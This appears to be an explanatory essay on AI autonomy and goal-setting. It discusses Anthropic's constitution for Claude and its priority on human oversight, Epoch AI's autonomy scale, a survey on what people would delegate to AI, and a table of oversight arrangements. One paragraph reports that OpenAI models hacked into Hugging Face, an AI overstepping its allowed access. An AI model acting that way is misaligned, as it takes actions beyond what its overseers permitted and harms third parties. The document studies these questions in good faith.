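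Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on the model's own judgement. It asks Claude to have good values and lets it refuse requests as a conscientious objector, even requests from Anthropic. But for now it ranks not undermining human oversight above Claude's broader ethical judgement. If Claude thinks it should depart from its principals' wishes, it should prefer the most cautious option, such as raising a concern or declining to continue.

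Anthropic's reasons are partly about Claude's situation. Claude often has limited context, can't always verify what people tell it, may be the target of deception, and can repeat the same mistake across many conversations. Training may also have given Claude bad values that neither it nor anyone else has noticed. In the constitution, Anthropic says it expects to follow the arrangement of widening scope, giving AI more freedom to act as trust in its values and behaviour grows.

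Forethought's argument that AI should volunteer help counts against a strict reading of OpenAI's rule, since an assistant that cared only about following its instructions might not mention suspicious deliveries. One objection to Anthropic's position is that a model with good values would sometimes do harm by deferring. Anthropic's constitution for Claude partly concedes this. It tells Claude to essentially rule out, for now, reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation, and acknowledges that an exemplary human professional might act differently.

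A document can't ensure that a model follows it. Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training in 2026 after finding that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company.

### Present practice in AI research

Both companies let AI choose many of the steps in their own research while people choose the problems. OpenAI describes its current system as a "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People also decide which ideas and results to pursue and whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

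Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development under human supervision and collaborated on most of the rest. Mint puts the combined share at more than 90%. These levels of involvement come from an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and AL4 counts as leading, but a person supplies the goal at both levels.

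The scale does not include identifying the problem until AL5, so by this measure Claude could lead all of Anthropic's research without ever choosing a research problem. A system that chose its own problems but left deployment to people would not qualify for AL5, so the headline figure might not show a gradual move towards setting larger goals. Ghaffary reports that Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators with access comparable to its employees', who might be able to check this more directly.

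Choosing the problems may not be the part of research that matters most. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI is incremental, and that even if Claude never becomes good at choosing problems, each researcher will be able to direct far more work than before. A poor choice of problem would then also waste more work. A researcher who spends a week on the wrong problem while directing 20 agents could waste 20 agent-weeks as well as their own week.

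### What people say they would delegate

Wheeler and colleagues asked 289 American adults how much of certain everyday tasks they would want an AI to do if it could do all of the work. Each person considered nine of 45 tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, giving 2,601 answers. In 15% of the answers, people wanted the AI to do the entire task, and in 16% they wanted it to do none of it.

| Area | AI should do the entire task | AI should do none of it |
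|---|---|---|
| Communication | 25.3% | Not reported |
| Travel | 21.1% | 10.4% |
| Personal finance | 17.0% | 18.7% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 10.0% | 31.8% |

People who trusted the AI more wanted it to do more. Those who worried that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted it to do less, even after the researchers controlled for other differences. People who had already used AI for the same task also wanted more automation. Familiarity may have built their confidence, or people who like automation may have been more likely to try it. If familiarity is the cause, people could give a machine more to do out of habit, without checking how well it has performed.

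The survey asked about tasks, so it is only indirect evidence about goals. Someone happy for an AI to book a flight may still want to decide where to go. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want AI to do much of the work while they keep some involvement or the final say. One participant wanted an AI to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". But only 8.8% of the written comments explicitly asked for oversight or control, while 48% asked the AI to carry out the task itself. The 8.8% figure may understate people's wish for control, since the question asked how the AI should do the task and did not mention approval, and people who wanted no automation at all did not get the question.

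All the participants had used AI before, and 62% had a positive view of it, so they may be more willing to delegate than Americans in general. Wheeler and colleagues describe an earlier study by Shao and colleagues that covered 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Workers in that study most often preferred an equal partnership with AI, and for nearly half of the tasks they wanted more human involvement than experts thought necessary.

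### Applying the arrangements to five choices

How much goal-setting people should leave to machines depends on whether anyone can score the result, how easily people can undo it, and who has to live with it. A team can retrain a robot with a new reward within a week, so it can let software try hundreds of rewards. Software can have nearly as much freedom to choose the next experiment if a bad choice wastes only a few hours of computing, but not if the experiment could damage equipment or affect people outside the laboratory. Managers must be accountable for a company's targets, and public policy must be set by a body that voters can remove. Nobody can score a machine's earlier choices of ultimate values, so it has no record that would justify widening its scope.

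| Choice | What the machine could do | What people would keep | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training reward | Search for rewards within set limits, and ask when good candidates lead to different behaviour | The standard for success, and checks for anything it leaves out | The search exploits a gap in the standard |
| The next experiment | Choose within a budget, ask before costly or risky runs, and gain scope as its unaided record grows | The research problem, and the power to narrow the scope again | A good record on familiar problems hides poor judgement on new ones |
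| A company target | Point out omissions after managers have written their own list, propose targets, and refuse unlawful ones | The final choice, with enough time to examine it | Managers approve whatever they see |
| A public policy | Compare branches using the same forecasts, and show who gains and loses under each | Authorisation by an accountable body, and the power to reverse it | The choice of branches decides the result |
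| Ultimate values | Point out omissions and conflicts, and raise objections | The choice itself, and the ability to revise it | People take on the machine's values without noticing |
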